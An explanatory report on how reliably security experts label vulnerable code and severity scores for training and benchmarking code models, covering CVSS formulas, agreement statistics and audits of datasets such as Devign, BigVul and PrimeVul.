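# How consistent are security experts as a training signal for code models?

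## What security experts judge, and how their labels reach a code model

A code model is a language model that writes, reviews or repairs software. Developers train such models partly on the judgements of security experts. An expert reads a piece of code, or a report about it, and records that the code is unsafe or that one version is safer than another. Developers also use similar judgements as answer keys when they test finished models. How much a model can learn from these labels depends on how consistent the experts are, which depends a good deal on what they were asked.

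Take a short function from an online shop, which looks up a customer's past orders for some product.

```python
def find_orders(db, customer, product):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + customer
             + "' AND product = '" + product + "'")
    return db.execute(query)
```

The customer's name comes from the shop's session record, and the product name is whatever the visitor typed into a search box. A visitor who types `lamp` sees their own lamp orders, but typing `x' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every order by every customer. This is SQL injection. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps public catalogues of security weaknesses, uses nearly the same function as an example in *CWE-89*, its reference entry for the flaw. The usual repair is a parameterised query, which sends the command and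 the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text can never become part of the command.

An expert who reviews this function may have to judge any of three things. The first is whether the function is vulnerable, meaning it contains a flaw that an attacker can use to cause harm the owner did not accept. The second is how severe the flaw is, given its consequences and preconditions. The third is the flaw's exploitability, meaning whether an attacker can turn it into a working attack, and how easily.

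Most reviewers would call the function vulnerable on sight, but what an attacker can do with it depends on the database. Suppose the attacker tries to delete the orders by typing a semicolon followed by a delete command. MITRE notes that this kind of attack works on Microsoft SQL Server 2000, which runs several statements in one go, but only produces an error on Oracle, which doesn't. Severity also depends on the account the shop uses to connect to its database. If that account can only read, the attacker can leak the orders but can't change them.

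Even the answer to the yes-or-no question is uncertain. If the server picks the product name from a fixed list, no outside text reaches the query, and the code no longer fits MITRE's definition, which requires externally influenced input. A reviewer who sees only these four lines can't tell where the name comes from. The lines also come without a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what access they start with and what must be protected. Without one, reviewers have to make up their own, and two reviewers may well make up different ones.

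### The public record of a flaw

When somebody discloses a software vulnerability, it receives a CVE identifier, such as CVE-2018-12534. The US standards institute, NIST, collects these records in its *National Vulnerability Database* (NVD), and its analysts have traditionally added a severity score and a weakness class from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Each CVE identifies one flaw in one product, but thousands can share a CWE number such as CWE-89, which identifies a kind of flaw.

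A flaw's class is a poor predictor of its severity. Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, republishes a record for CVE-2016-10378, a high-severity SQL injection in the website software e107 that only a logged-in administrator can carry out. Another record at CIRCL covers CVE-2018-12534, a critical-severity SQL injection in a WordPress chat plugin. The one-sentence description of the plugin flaw includes nothing about who the attacker has to be.

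Until April 2026, NIST gave every CVE in the NVD its own severity score, even when the organisation submitting the record had already provided one. After submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026) announced that it would analyse only CVEs that meet certain priority criteria, and would no longer routinely add its own score when the submitter had provided one. A label from 2023 is therefore likely to reflect a government analyst's judgement, while one from late 2026 may reflect that of the submitter, which is often the vendor of the flawed product.

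### How eight answers become a severity score

Most of these scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST, an association of incident response teams, maintains. In version 3.1 the rater never picks the number. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, set out the eight base metrics that the rater fills in instead:

| Metric | What the rater decides | Values |
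|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker must get | Network, adjacent, local, physical |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success needs conditions outside the attacker's control | Low, high |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker must already have | None, low, high |
| User Interaction | Whether another person must take part | None, required |
| Scope | Whether the harm crosses into components beyond the flawed one's security boundary | Unchanged, changed |
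| Confidentiality | How much information leaks | None, low, high |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | None, low, high |
| Availability | How far the attacker can put the component out of service | None, low, high |

Each value stands for a fixed number, and a formula does the rest. When scope is unchanged, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* reduce to this:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction
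- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)]
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

A flaw with no impact scores 0. When scope changes, the impact formula is different and the sum goes up by 8%. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical.

The shop's function shows how much rides on the answers. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, a guide from a security vendor, gives the number for a network attack as 0.85, for low complexity as 0.77 and for no privileges as 0.85. The specification gives 0.85 for no user interaction, 0.62 for low privileges and 0.56 for each high impact. An attacker who needs no account and can only read the orders then produces an exploitability of about 3.89 and an impact of about 3.60, which rounds up to 7.5. Changing two assumptions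 about the shop gives four scores for the same code:

| Who can reach the search box | What the database account may do | Base score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with an account | Read | 6.5 | Medium |
| Anyone | Read | 7.5 | High |
| Customers with an account | Read, change and delete | 8.8 | High |
| Anyone | Read, change and delete | 9.8 | Critical |

All four are correct applications of the formula. Two experts who disagree by a whole band may not disagree about the code at all. (They may also just be inconsistent: Wunder and colleagues found that 68% of 59 CVSS users gave different severity ratings to the same vulnerabilities nine months later.)

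The "exploitability" part of the CVSS formula covers only the preconditions for an attack, so a high value is no evidence that anyone has built one. NIST warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS does not measure risk. Its analysts rate only the base metrics, which leave out current threat activity and the circumstances of any particular organisation. When a vendor withholds details, the analysts assume the worst, and they give a flaw with no published details a 10.0. A 10.0 in a dataset can therefore mean either that the flaw is known to be severe or that its details were never published.

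Version 4.0 came out on 1 November 2023, according to NIST's *NVD CVSS v4.0 Official Support*. It drops Scope and rates impact separately for the vulnerable system and for other systems that the attack affects. It also splits the old complexity metric in two by adding a metric for attack requirements. These changes can put the same flaw in a different severity band, so a dataset that mixes versions contains scores on different scales. In *CVSS V4.0*, an explainer from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, a Node.js vulnerability scores 7.3 under version 3.1 and 5.4 under version 4.0.

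### How a label trains or tests a model

Developers build code models in stages, which the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes from data curation to reinforcement learning. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on prompts paired with good answers, which makes those answers more probable. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* that this stage gives the model no examples of bad answers.

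A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label for which is better. For the prompt "look up a customer's orders by product", the better answer might be a parameterised query and the worse one the function above. A developer can use many such pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. In the standard method, the probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A's reward is 2 points higher, this probability is about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the labels, so a reversed label pushes the rewards in the wrong direction. Direct preference optimisation trains the code model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

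In reinforcement learning, the code model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer can be a reward model or a much cruder formula. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) adds 0.6 times a score for passing tests to 0.4 times a security score from Bandit, a program that scans Python for insecure patterns, and no expert reviews the answers. In the pilot evaluation Bandit flagged nothing, so every model got full marks for security and that part of the reward could not be used to compare them.

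Reward models are also useful after training. *SecCodePRM* (2026) sampled 20 candidate programs per task and kept the top one, three or five, ranked either by a reward model or by the code model's own probabilities. The reward model's rankings gave correct and secure code more often.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an answer key. For vulnerability detection, the key is usually a list of labeled functions, and a model loses the point when its answer differs from the label, even if the label is wrong. For secure code generation, the key may be a test or a scanner instead.

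### The routes from expert to model

The companies behind the largest code models disclose little about who labels their security data, what the labelers see or how many of them review each item. Most of what is known comes from academic datasets, and for some of the ways labels reach a model, even those datasets contain only a similar kind of label.

Direct annotation is well documented. To build the Devign dataset, four security researchers spent 600 hours sorting commits (recorded changes to a program) from two open-source projects, FFmpeg and QEMU, by whether each one fixed a vulnerability. Any function changed by a fixing commit was then labeled vulnerable in its earlier form. When *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) rechecked 100 random functions labeled vulnerable, 68 contained a vulnerability, 23 did not, and nine fell into neither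 group. Some of the wrong labels may come from the labeling rule rather than the experts, since a commit that fixes a flaw often cleans up other code as well. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) addresses this by building a version of its data from commits that changed only one function. The paper's sources include 624 Java vulnerabilities whose fixes experts had tracked down, so in this case expert work did reach a language model.

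Other datasets use judgements that experts made for another purpose. *DiverseVul* (2023) takes its fixes from security issue websites, on the grounds that these reflect the views of developers and security analysts. It gets 18,945 vulnerable functions from 7,514 commits, about two and a half per commit. PrimeVul, the dataset in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), is stricter. It accepts a function under either of two rules. The first requires the NVD description to name the function, or to name its file if the commit changed no other function in that file. The second requires that the commit changed no other function at all. This leaves 6,968 vulnerable functions from 6,827 commits, about one per commit. The paper's reason for trusting the descriptions is that human experts have analysed the CVEs. These labels seem to be used to train code-writing models too, since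 *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) trains one on a dataset named PrimeVul+.

These datasets take from the records whether code is vulnerable, and sometimes its weakness class. The same records also include a severity rating. A developer who wanted a model to rank flaws would have an obvious reason to copy it, but it is an inference that code-model developers do so.

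Published security work mostly gets its preference pairs by editing code or by using another model's preferences. Yin and colleagues study "human code preferences", but they made their 3,145 security pairs by injecting vulnerabilities into working solutions to programming problems. *Themis* (2026) trains its reward models partly on 1,354 security pairs made by writing synthetic fixes for vulnerable code. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) uses preferences distilled from another model, and trains its model to name the CWE class before writing the secure version. Expert knowledge informs the catalogue of weaknesses and the choice of what to inject, but no expert compares two answers and picks one. Laboratories may well pay security professionals to do this, which would fit their general practice, but there is little public evidence that they do.

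Yin and colleagues trained six small models on these manufactured labels, using only the preferred answer from each pair. This raised the models' share of secure answers on a benchmark from 70–77% to 84–90%.

Experts can also write down a rule and let a machine apply it. The modern form would be a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to grade answers, though its use for security in the big laboratories is again inferred. The closest documented case is older and simpler. For *Enhancing Code Vulnerability Detection via Vulnerability-Preserving Data Augmentation* (2024), professional security researchers read many commits and condensed them into keywords for each type of vulnerability. A program then searched 1,614 C projects and labelled each commit by the keywords it matched, discarding any that matched more than one type. A rule like this is perfectly consistent across commits,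 but it also repeats any mistakes its writers made.

Finally, people can check a sample of an automated judge's output. *Shallow or Deep?* (2021) used a filter to pick out commits whose messages described a vulnerability fix, and two of the researchers independently reviewed 384 of them. After discussing the 45 on which they disagreed, they concluded that 90.3% of the sample were real fixes. This small review was used to support a dataset of about 315,000 pairs of functions. A laboratory that uses a language model as its judge would presumably run a similar check with its own experts, though this too is an inference.

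## Agreement, repeatability and accuracy, and how each is measured

Two researchers checked 384 vulnerability fixes and gave the same verdict on 339 of them, or 88%. That percentage measures inter-rater agreement, which is how often different people give the same item the same label. It doesn't measure accuracy, which is how often their labels match the right answers, or intra-rater agreement (repeatability), which is how often one person gives the same item the same label on two occasions.

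Agreement is the easiest of these to observe. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that researchers can see how often two annotators match each other, but not how often either matches the correct label. On yes-or-no questions, agreement still limits the possible range of accuracy. When two annotators disagree, exactly one is right, and when they agree, both are right or both are wrong. If they agree 88% of the time, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 6% to 94%.

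A narrower answer requires an assumption about the reviewers' mistakes. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. An analyst who sees 82% agreement can reverse the calculation and infer 90% accuracy, but only if the mistakes are independent, and security reviewers with similar training probably miss some of the same vulnerabilities.

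Suppose a developer fixes half of the shop's function from the previous section. The function now passes the product name separately from the database command, but it still inserts the customer's name directly into the command. Two reviewers approve the code because the customer's name comes from the shop's own session record. If customers choose their own names when they sign up, an attacker can register a name that contains a database command, so both reviewers are wrong even though they agree completely.

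Conversely, two reviewers can disagree about the original function while each is right about the shop they have in mind, because the code doesn't show where the product name comes from.

Repeatability is weak evidence of agreement or accuracy. Tinsley and Weiss (1975) note in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments* that three raters could disagree completely while each repeated their own ratings perfectly. They also warn that raters who score the same material again too soon may repeat their earlier answers from memory.

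### Slips, leniency and different readings

Raters can miss the right answer in different ways. In this invented example, each rater scores the severity of four flaws from 0 to 10:

| Flaw | Right score | Careless rater | Lenient rater | Rater with a different reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection in a search box | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Malformed PDF crashes a document reader | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
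| Malformed image takes over a photo app | 7 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Login page reveals which usernames exist | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The careless rater makes random mistakes, so a repeat rating would show mistakes on different flaws. Averaging over many raters mostly cancels these out. The lenient rater scores every flaw one point too low and will probably do the same next year. An analyst can correct for this by adding a point, if they can find out how lenient the rater is.

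The last rater counts a file that arrives by email as a network attack, and so scores both file flaws two points too high. This error is as repeatable as leniency, but correcting it requires someone to settle what "network attack" means, because shifting the whole column up or down won't fix it.

How much leniency matters depends on how the scores are used. Tinsley and Weiss give an invented example in which three judges rank ten people in the same order, but their average scores are 3, 5 and 7 on a nine-point scale. The intraclass correlation, a standard measure of consistency for numerical ratings, is 1.00 if the analyst ignores the differences between the judges' averages and 0.18 if the analyst counts them as error. Leniency cancels out when one expert compares both answers in a preference pair, but not when a developer builds the pair from one expert's score for answer A and another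 expert's score for answer B.

### When vulnerabilities are rare

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, it is the share of all pairs of ratings on the same item that match. It is easy to understand, but it can be misleadingly high when most code is safe.

Imagine that two reviewers check the same 1,000 functions. Each flags 20 as vulnerable, but only five functions are on both lists:

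| | Reviewer B flags it | Reviewer B passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A flags it** | 5 | 15 |
| **Reviewer A passes it** | 15 | 965 |

They agree on 970 functions, or 97%. But two people who each picked 20 functions at random would agree on about 96%. Several coefficients are designed to correct for chance agreement. In the formulas below, A is the percent agreement written as a fraction, and E is the agreement expected by chance under the given coefficient.

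- Cohen's kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E). To get E, multiply the two raters' rates of using each label, then add up the results. Here E = 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608.
- Krippendorff's alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). The observed part compares labels on the same item, and the expected part compares labels drawn from the whole pile. Here they are 0.03 and 0.0392.
- Gwet's AC1 = (A − E) / (1 − E), but with a different E. For each label, take its average share of the ratings, p, and work out p × (1 − p). Add these up and divide by the number of labels minus one. Here E = 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392.

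All three equal 1 when the raters agree perfectly, and 0 when they agree only as often as the coefficient expects from chance. On these labels they give very different verdicts:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 97% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.235 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.235 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.969 |

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that kappa overcorrects for chance agreement. Raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and people who guess between two labels should use each about half the time. A set of labels that is 98% "safe" therefore suggests little guessing.

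In Gwet's main example, two raters agree on 94.4% of 125 items, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. AC1 would be 0.94. Gwet treats the negative value as a paradox, but the raters agree on none of the seven items that either of them puts in the rare category. If that category were "vulnerable", Scott's pi would be a better guide to those labels than AC1.

Gwet is right that kappa depends on how common the flaw is, even when the raters' skill stays the same. Two reviewers who are each right 95% of the time, on both vulnerable and safe code, and whose mistakes are independent will agree on 90.5% of functions regardless of how many are vulnerable. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the functions are vulnerable, but 0.14 if one in 100 is. Comparing kappas from two datasets with very different rates of vulnerable code is therefore misleading.

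The lower value still reflects a real problem. Among 10,000 functions of which 100 are vulnerable, each of these reviewers correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495. Only 16% of the flagged functions are vulnerable, so a model trained on those flags learns mostly from false alarms. The four counts in the table show this more clearly than any single coefficient, and dataset builders could publish them.

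Kappa can be high for security labels. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2024), two people checked solutions to two programming problems for a fixed list of weaknesses. They had to settle fewer than 5% of cases by discussion, and their kappa was 0.962. The narrow question and short pieces of code probably helped.

### Near misses between severity bands

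Severity bands are ordered, so confusing high with critical is a smaller mistake than confusing low with critical. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) presents alpha as a general measure for many kinds of data, including numerical values. The version in *krippendorffsalpha*, an article about a statistics package, squares the difference between two ratings, so a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement. AC2, a weighted form of Gwet's coefficient, also gives partial credit for ratings that are close.

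The choice between them can change the result a good deal. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, asked eight people to rate threats to a payment system for AI shopping agents. The raters answered questions about each threat, and a formula turned their answers into severity bands. For the same ratings of 25 threats, the paper gives these results:

| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
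|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement between pairs of raters | 92.3% | 84.6–98.0% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.802 | 0.520–0.978 |
| Gwet's AC2, squared differences | 0.984 | 0.963–1.000 |

The study aimed for an AC2 reliably above 0.61, a threshold from a scale for kappa. AC2 passed easily, but alpha's interval extends well below 0.61, so the same ratings would have failed if the target had applied to alpha. Aviv and colleagues acknowledge that 0.61 is not a validated threshold for AC2 and report all three measures for that reason. They also found that 111 of 120 ratings matched the original severity band. Because a single rater had set the original bands, the matches are further evidence of agreement, not accuracy.

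### Many raters and a single flaw

Alpha is no use for a single flaw. All the labels then belong to the same item, so the observed and expected disagreement are equal and alpha is 0 for any split vote, whether it is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. Finn's coefficient avoids this by comparing the raters with people who answer at random:

- Finn's coefficient = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance of random answers)

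With several items, the numerator is the average of their variances. AgreeStat's *Finn's Coefficient of Reliability* gives the variance of random answers as (q − 1)(q + 1)/12 for q evenly spaced values. That variance is 0.25 for a metric with two values and 1.25 for one with four.

Wunder and colleagues used this coefficient in their survey of CVSS users, in which nearly 100 people rated each flaw. On the Scope metric, about 60% chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed". Coding these answers as 0 and 1 gives a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and a coefficient of 1 − 0.24/0.25 = 0.04. The published values for five flaws range from 0.035 to 0.080. With a 60/40 split, two raters picked at random agree only 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they answered by coin toss.

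Attack Vector has four values instead of two. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% of raters chose network and 30% chose local, which is two steps from network. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 2² = 0.84, and the coefficient is 1 − 0.84/1.25 = 0.33. On the scale Wunder and colleagues use, this is "poor" agreement.

For another flaw, which lets an attacker intercept traffic between two parties, about 60% chose network and nearly 30% chose adjacent. The votes were about as divided as before, but the coefficient was 0.746, which counts as "moderate" agreement. Wunder and colleagues explain that the main difference between the two cases is the distance between the two popular answers, since adjacent is only one step from network.

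Nothing about the flaws makes these steps equal. CVSS version 3.1 itself assigns 0.85 to network, 0.62 to adjacent, 0.55 to local and 0.20 to physical, which puts adjacent and local close together. AgreeStat's general version of the formula accepts uneven values like these. A 70/30 split then gives the following results:

| The vote splits 70/30 between | Finn's coefficient, equal steps | Finn's coefficient, CVSS 3.1 values |
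|---|---|---|
| Network and adjacent | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Network and local | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Network and physical | −0.51 | −0.63 |

In every row, two raters picked at random choose the same value 58% of the time. The CVSS values are useful to a developer who wants to know how much the disagreement will change the final score. If a model has to predict the exact metric value, the 58% is more informative than any of the coefficients.

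The baseline of random answers is also questionable because, as Tinsley and Weiss point out, the formula assumes random raters would use every value equally often. If real raters avoid the extremes, the coefficient comes out too high. For example, few people would call a browser flaw a physical attack. If raters seriously considered only network and local for the Chrome flaw, random answers would have a variance of 1, and the coefficient would fall from 0.33 to 0.16.

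### How well a model can predict an expert

If an expert would call a borderline function vulnerable eight times out of ten, two separate reviews by that expert would match 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A model given only the code does best by answering "vulnerable" every time, which would match the expert 80% of the time. Whatever causes the other 20% isn't in the code, so more training data won't help the model predict it.

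An expert's repeat rate limits how often a model can match that expert. If the expert's two answers are independent and the probability of each possible answer stays the same, the model's match rate can't exceed the square root of the repeat rate. In the survey's follow-up, 19 of 32 people (59%) gave one flaw the same severity as they had nine months earlier. Under these assumptions, even a model with each person's exact probabilities would match their answers at most about 77% of the time.

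A model can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other, although people often assume it can't. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to argue this, and notes that many real systems have already done it. If two experts each independently call the borderline function vulnerable 80% of the time, they agree with each other 68% of the time. A model that always says "vulnerable" agrees with each of them 80% of the time, because only the expert's answer varies.

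A model can have an even bigger advantage at predicting the average of many experts. Suppose a large group gives a flaw an average severity of 7, and a typical member's score is 1.5 points away from that because of slips or leniency. A model trained on the whole group's scores cannot learn the slips, so its predictions tend towards the average. If its prediction is within a point of 7, it is closer to the group's average than a typical member's score is.

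Predicting the group's average answer is only useful if that average is meaningful. If everyone misreads the question in the same way, the model learns the misreading. If half the group reads it one way and says 5 while the other half says 9, the model learns to say 7, which nobody believes. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects to treating such variation as noise, because doing so assumes a single right answer. For the shop's function, the best label may be "vulnerable if visitors can type the product name", which averaging yes and no answers can't produce.

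## How experts decide whether code is vulnerable

The best label for the shop's function had an "if" in it, and many of the functions in vulnerability datasets need one too. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, give the example of a function that cuts an array into equal slices and crashes when the requested number of slices is zero. A simplified version looks like this:

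```c
int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits) {
    return input_size / num_splits;
}
```

Dividing by zero normally crashes a C program, but an attacker can only cause the crash if some other part of the program passes in a zero. Suppose the program calls the function from one place:

```c
int split_checked(int input_size, int num_splits) {
    if (num_splits < 1) return -1;
    return slice_size(input_size, num_splits);
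}
```

This caller turns zero away, so the function is safe. Then a developer adds another caller, which takes the number from a file:

```c
int split_from_file(int input_size, const Model *model) {
    return slice_size(input_size, model->num_splits);
}
```

Now anyone who can supply the file can crash the program. `slice_size` has become vulnerable, although nobody has edited it.

Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability can also depend on the threat model. A bug that lets a file crash the program may not count in a phone app that only opens the file that ships inside it, because an attacker who can swap that file can probably do much worse. In a web service that opens files customers upload, the same bug lets one customer take the service down for all the others. The answer can depend on configuration too. Risse and colleagues describe a function in JasPer, an image library, that can write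 past the end of a buffer only if the developer compiles the library without a certain option.

To measure how common this is, two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours reviewing 300 functions that three popular datasets label vulnerable. They had the fix, the CVE report where there was one, and up to 15 minutes per function. They judged 151 of the functions to be truly vulnerable, and in every case they needed information from outside the function to decide. About nine times in ten, that information was another function that the code calls or a value that its callers pass in. For 82 of 90 functions labeled safe, they also invented a context that would make the function vulnerable.

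The second result is weaker than it sounds, because a determined researcher can write a dangerous caller for almost any function, and the real program may not contain one. The first result depends on how sure a reviewer has to be. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, checked whether samples in a dataset of vulnerability repairs contained everything needed to confirm the flaw and the repair. More than half did, and 44% were incomplete. Their samples came with the suspect lines marked and the weakness class attached, which may have made it easier to judge a function complete. Still, experts seem to disagree even about how much context they need.

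Reviewers can agree very well even without context. For *LLMVul* (2026), a dataset of C and C++ functions written by language models, two raters labeled 100 functions after seeing only the code and a CWE class. Their kappa was 0.79, higher than the 0.64 that Risse and colleagues reached with the fix and the CVE report. Most of the vulnerable functions in *LLMVul* had triggered a scanner's warning about a dangerous library function, and calls to such functions are easy to spot. Raters may also agree because they make the same assumption about the missing context, for example that every input is hostile, whether or not it is true of the actual program.

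### Searching an application and checking a list

Reviewers at work usually have to search a whole application, with nobody to point out the suspicious function. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a Berkeley dissertation, includes a study of 30 hired reviewers who each examined the same small content management system. The system had seven known vulnerabilities of three kinds: SQL injection, cross-site scripting (which runs an attacker's script in another visitor's browser) and cross-site request forgery (which makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend).

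None of the 30 reviewers found all seven vulnerabilities. Results varied a lot among reviewers, and neither experience nor education predicted who would do well. With only 30 people, though, a correlation weaker than about 0.36 would not be statistically significant, so experience may still help somewhat. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that they differed partly in how readily they report problems, and not only in skill.

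These results seem to conflict with the Copilot study by Asare and colleagues, in which two coders reached a kappa of 0.962, but those coders had a much easier task. For each short solution, they answered 11 or 12 yes-or-no questions, one per weakness on a list. Asare and colleagues had designed the programming problems so that these weaknesses could appear, and one of the coders was an author of the study. They say that other vulnerabilities were possible, but these couldn't cause a disagreement because the coders were asked only about the listed weaknesses.

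The hired reviewers had to decide where to look, what to count and when to stop. If two reviewers each independently find half of an application's vulnerabilities, their results will match on half of the vulnerabilities, which both found or both missed, and differ on the other half, giving a kappa of 0. Yet they might agree on every entry if given the full list. An open search therefore measures attention as well as judgement. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues note in *Less is More* that developers often miss even well-known, easily detected vulnerabilities in code review, and that reviewers' attitude and habits may be a large part of the cause.

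In *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026), two annotators judged whether AI-written repairs had left the code insecure, and they agreed on 54 of 60 candidates. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), raters had to confirm similar failures and sort them into categories. Nine cases ended up in the category for code whose security depends on where it is deployed.

| Study | What two raters had to decide | Kappa |
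|---|---|---|
| Asare and colleagues | Whether each listed weakness is in a short solution | 0.96 |
| *LLMVul* | Whether a function is vulnerable, given a CWE class | 0.79 |
| *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* | Whether a suspected failure is real | 0.74 |
| *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* | Whether a suspected failure is real, and of what kind | 0.71 |
| Risse and colleagues | Whether a function was the source of a vulnerability | 0.64 |

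The proportion of vulnerable code varied between studies, which affects kappa, so small differences in this table mean little. In most of the studies, the raters were colleagues using shared criteria, and strangers would probably agree less.

### Rechecking the datasets

Most vulnerability datasets, like Devign, label every function changed by a fixing commit as vulnerable. Several teams have rechecked samples of these labels by hand. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023), two raters with two to five years of experience examined 70 functions per dataset. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, which introduced PrimeVul, two researchers and a senior security expert voted on 50.

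Devign has now been through four of these rechecks, including the one in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* from earlier in this report. The share of "vulnerable" labels that survived varies enormously:

| Recheck of Devign | Functions | Labels upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues | 70 | 80% |
| *Uncovering the Limits* | 100 | 68% |
| Risse and colleagues | 100 | 47% |
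| *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* | 50 | 24% |

Samples of this size have a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, so sampling error can't explain a range from 24% to 80%. The teams applied different definitions. Croft and colleagues upheld a label if the changed lines were relevant to the reported flaw, and they also upheld it in doubtful cases, such as a function that merely calls a vulnerable one. Risse and colleagues upheld a label only if the function itself was the source of the flaw. When a check could have gone in either the caller or the function it calls, they counted only the called function as vulnerable. In the example above, this rule makes `slice_size` vulnerable and `split_from_file` safe. The PrimeVul annotators also rejected a label when the vulnerability was spread across several functions.

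The difference in definitions better explains the gap between Risse and colleagues' results and those of Croft's team. Risse and colleagues suggest another explanation, that Croft's team also checked functions labeled safe, where mistakes are rarer. But Croft and colleagues write that they checked only functions labeled vulnerable.

The two teams also reviewed 70 of the same functions from another dataset, BigVul. In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared the teams' verdicts and found that they matched on 77% of the functions, with a kappa of 0.55. Within each team, the kappas before discussion were 0.63 and 0.64. So the labels from even a careful audit are unreliable, and a second team would overturn some of them.

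### Mistakes by people and mistakes by the rule

Risse and colleagues sorted the wrong labels in their three samples of 100 by cause, which helps to separate the experts' mistakes from the rule's:

| Dataset | The commit didn't fix a vulnerability | The function changed only to fit the fix | The change was unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 13 | 29 | 19 |
| Devign | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| DiverseVul | 1 | 23 | 11 |

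Security researchers had checked the commits in Devign, so the 27 errors in the first column are mistakes that reviewers missed. Risse and colleagues attribute these errors to the keyword search that picked the commits, but the researchers were supposed to catch its mistakes. The other 23 errors come from the rule. Croft and colleagues found far fewer errors that reviewers missed in Devign, five in 70 functions. Depending on the audit, the annotators account for wrong labels on 7% to 27% of the "vulnerable" functions.

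In BigVul and DiverseVul, most of the errors come from the labeling rule. Zhang and Chen give an example from zstd, a compression library. The commit that fixes CVE-2019-11922 changes four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. But the commit added a missing buffer-size check to only one of them, and added only logging statements to the other three. When Zhang and Chen's AI agent ran the old code on a specially built input, the function missing the check wrote one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, while the others ran without a fault. The public record also misclassifies the flaw as a race condition (an error in the timing of simultaneous operations), which can't be a result of the labeling rule.

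People label code much more accurately when they judge each function than when they review whole commits. Experts labeled each of the 1,606 functions in a small dataset called SVEN, and the PrimeVul annotators upheld 94% of the "vulnerable" labels they sampled. They upheld 86% and 92% of the labels from PrimeVul's own two stricter rules. These figures are too close to rank, because each sample had only 50 functions and PrimeVul's creators were grading their own work. They still show that a narrow automatic rule can be more accurate than expert review of whole commits.

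"Safe" labels are harder to audit because nobody can prove that a function has no vulnerabilities. Datasets mostly apply the label to code with no reported vulnerabilities. *Beyond the Diff* (2026) introduces a dataset of about 500,000 functions with a confidence tier for each label. It acknowledges that functions left unchanged by vulnerability fixes may contain unknown vulnerabilities. When Zhang and Chen pooled BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, about 10% of the 25,807 distinct functions labeled vulnerable also appeared with a "safe" label.

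In their main project, Zhang and Chen tested all 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in the three datasets by running the code. Their agent confirmed 57%, rejected 19%, and left almost all the rest undecided. In a blinded review of 581 of these decisions, two of the researchers agreed with 545.

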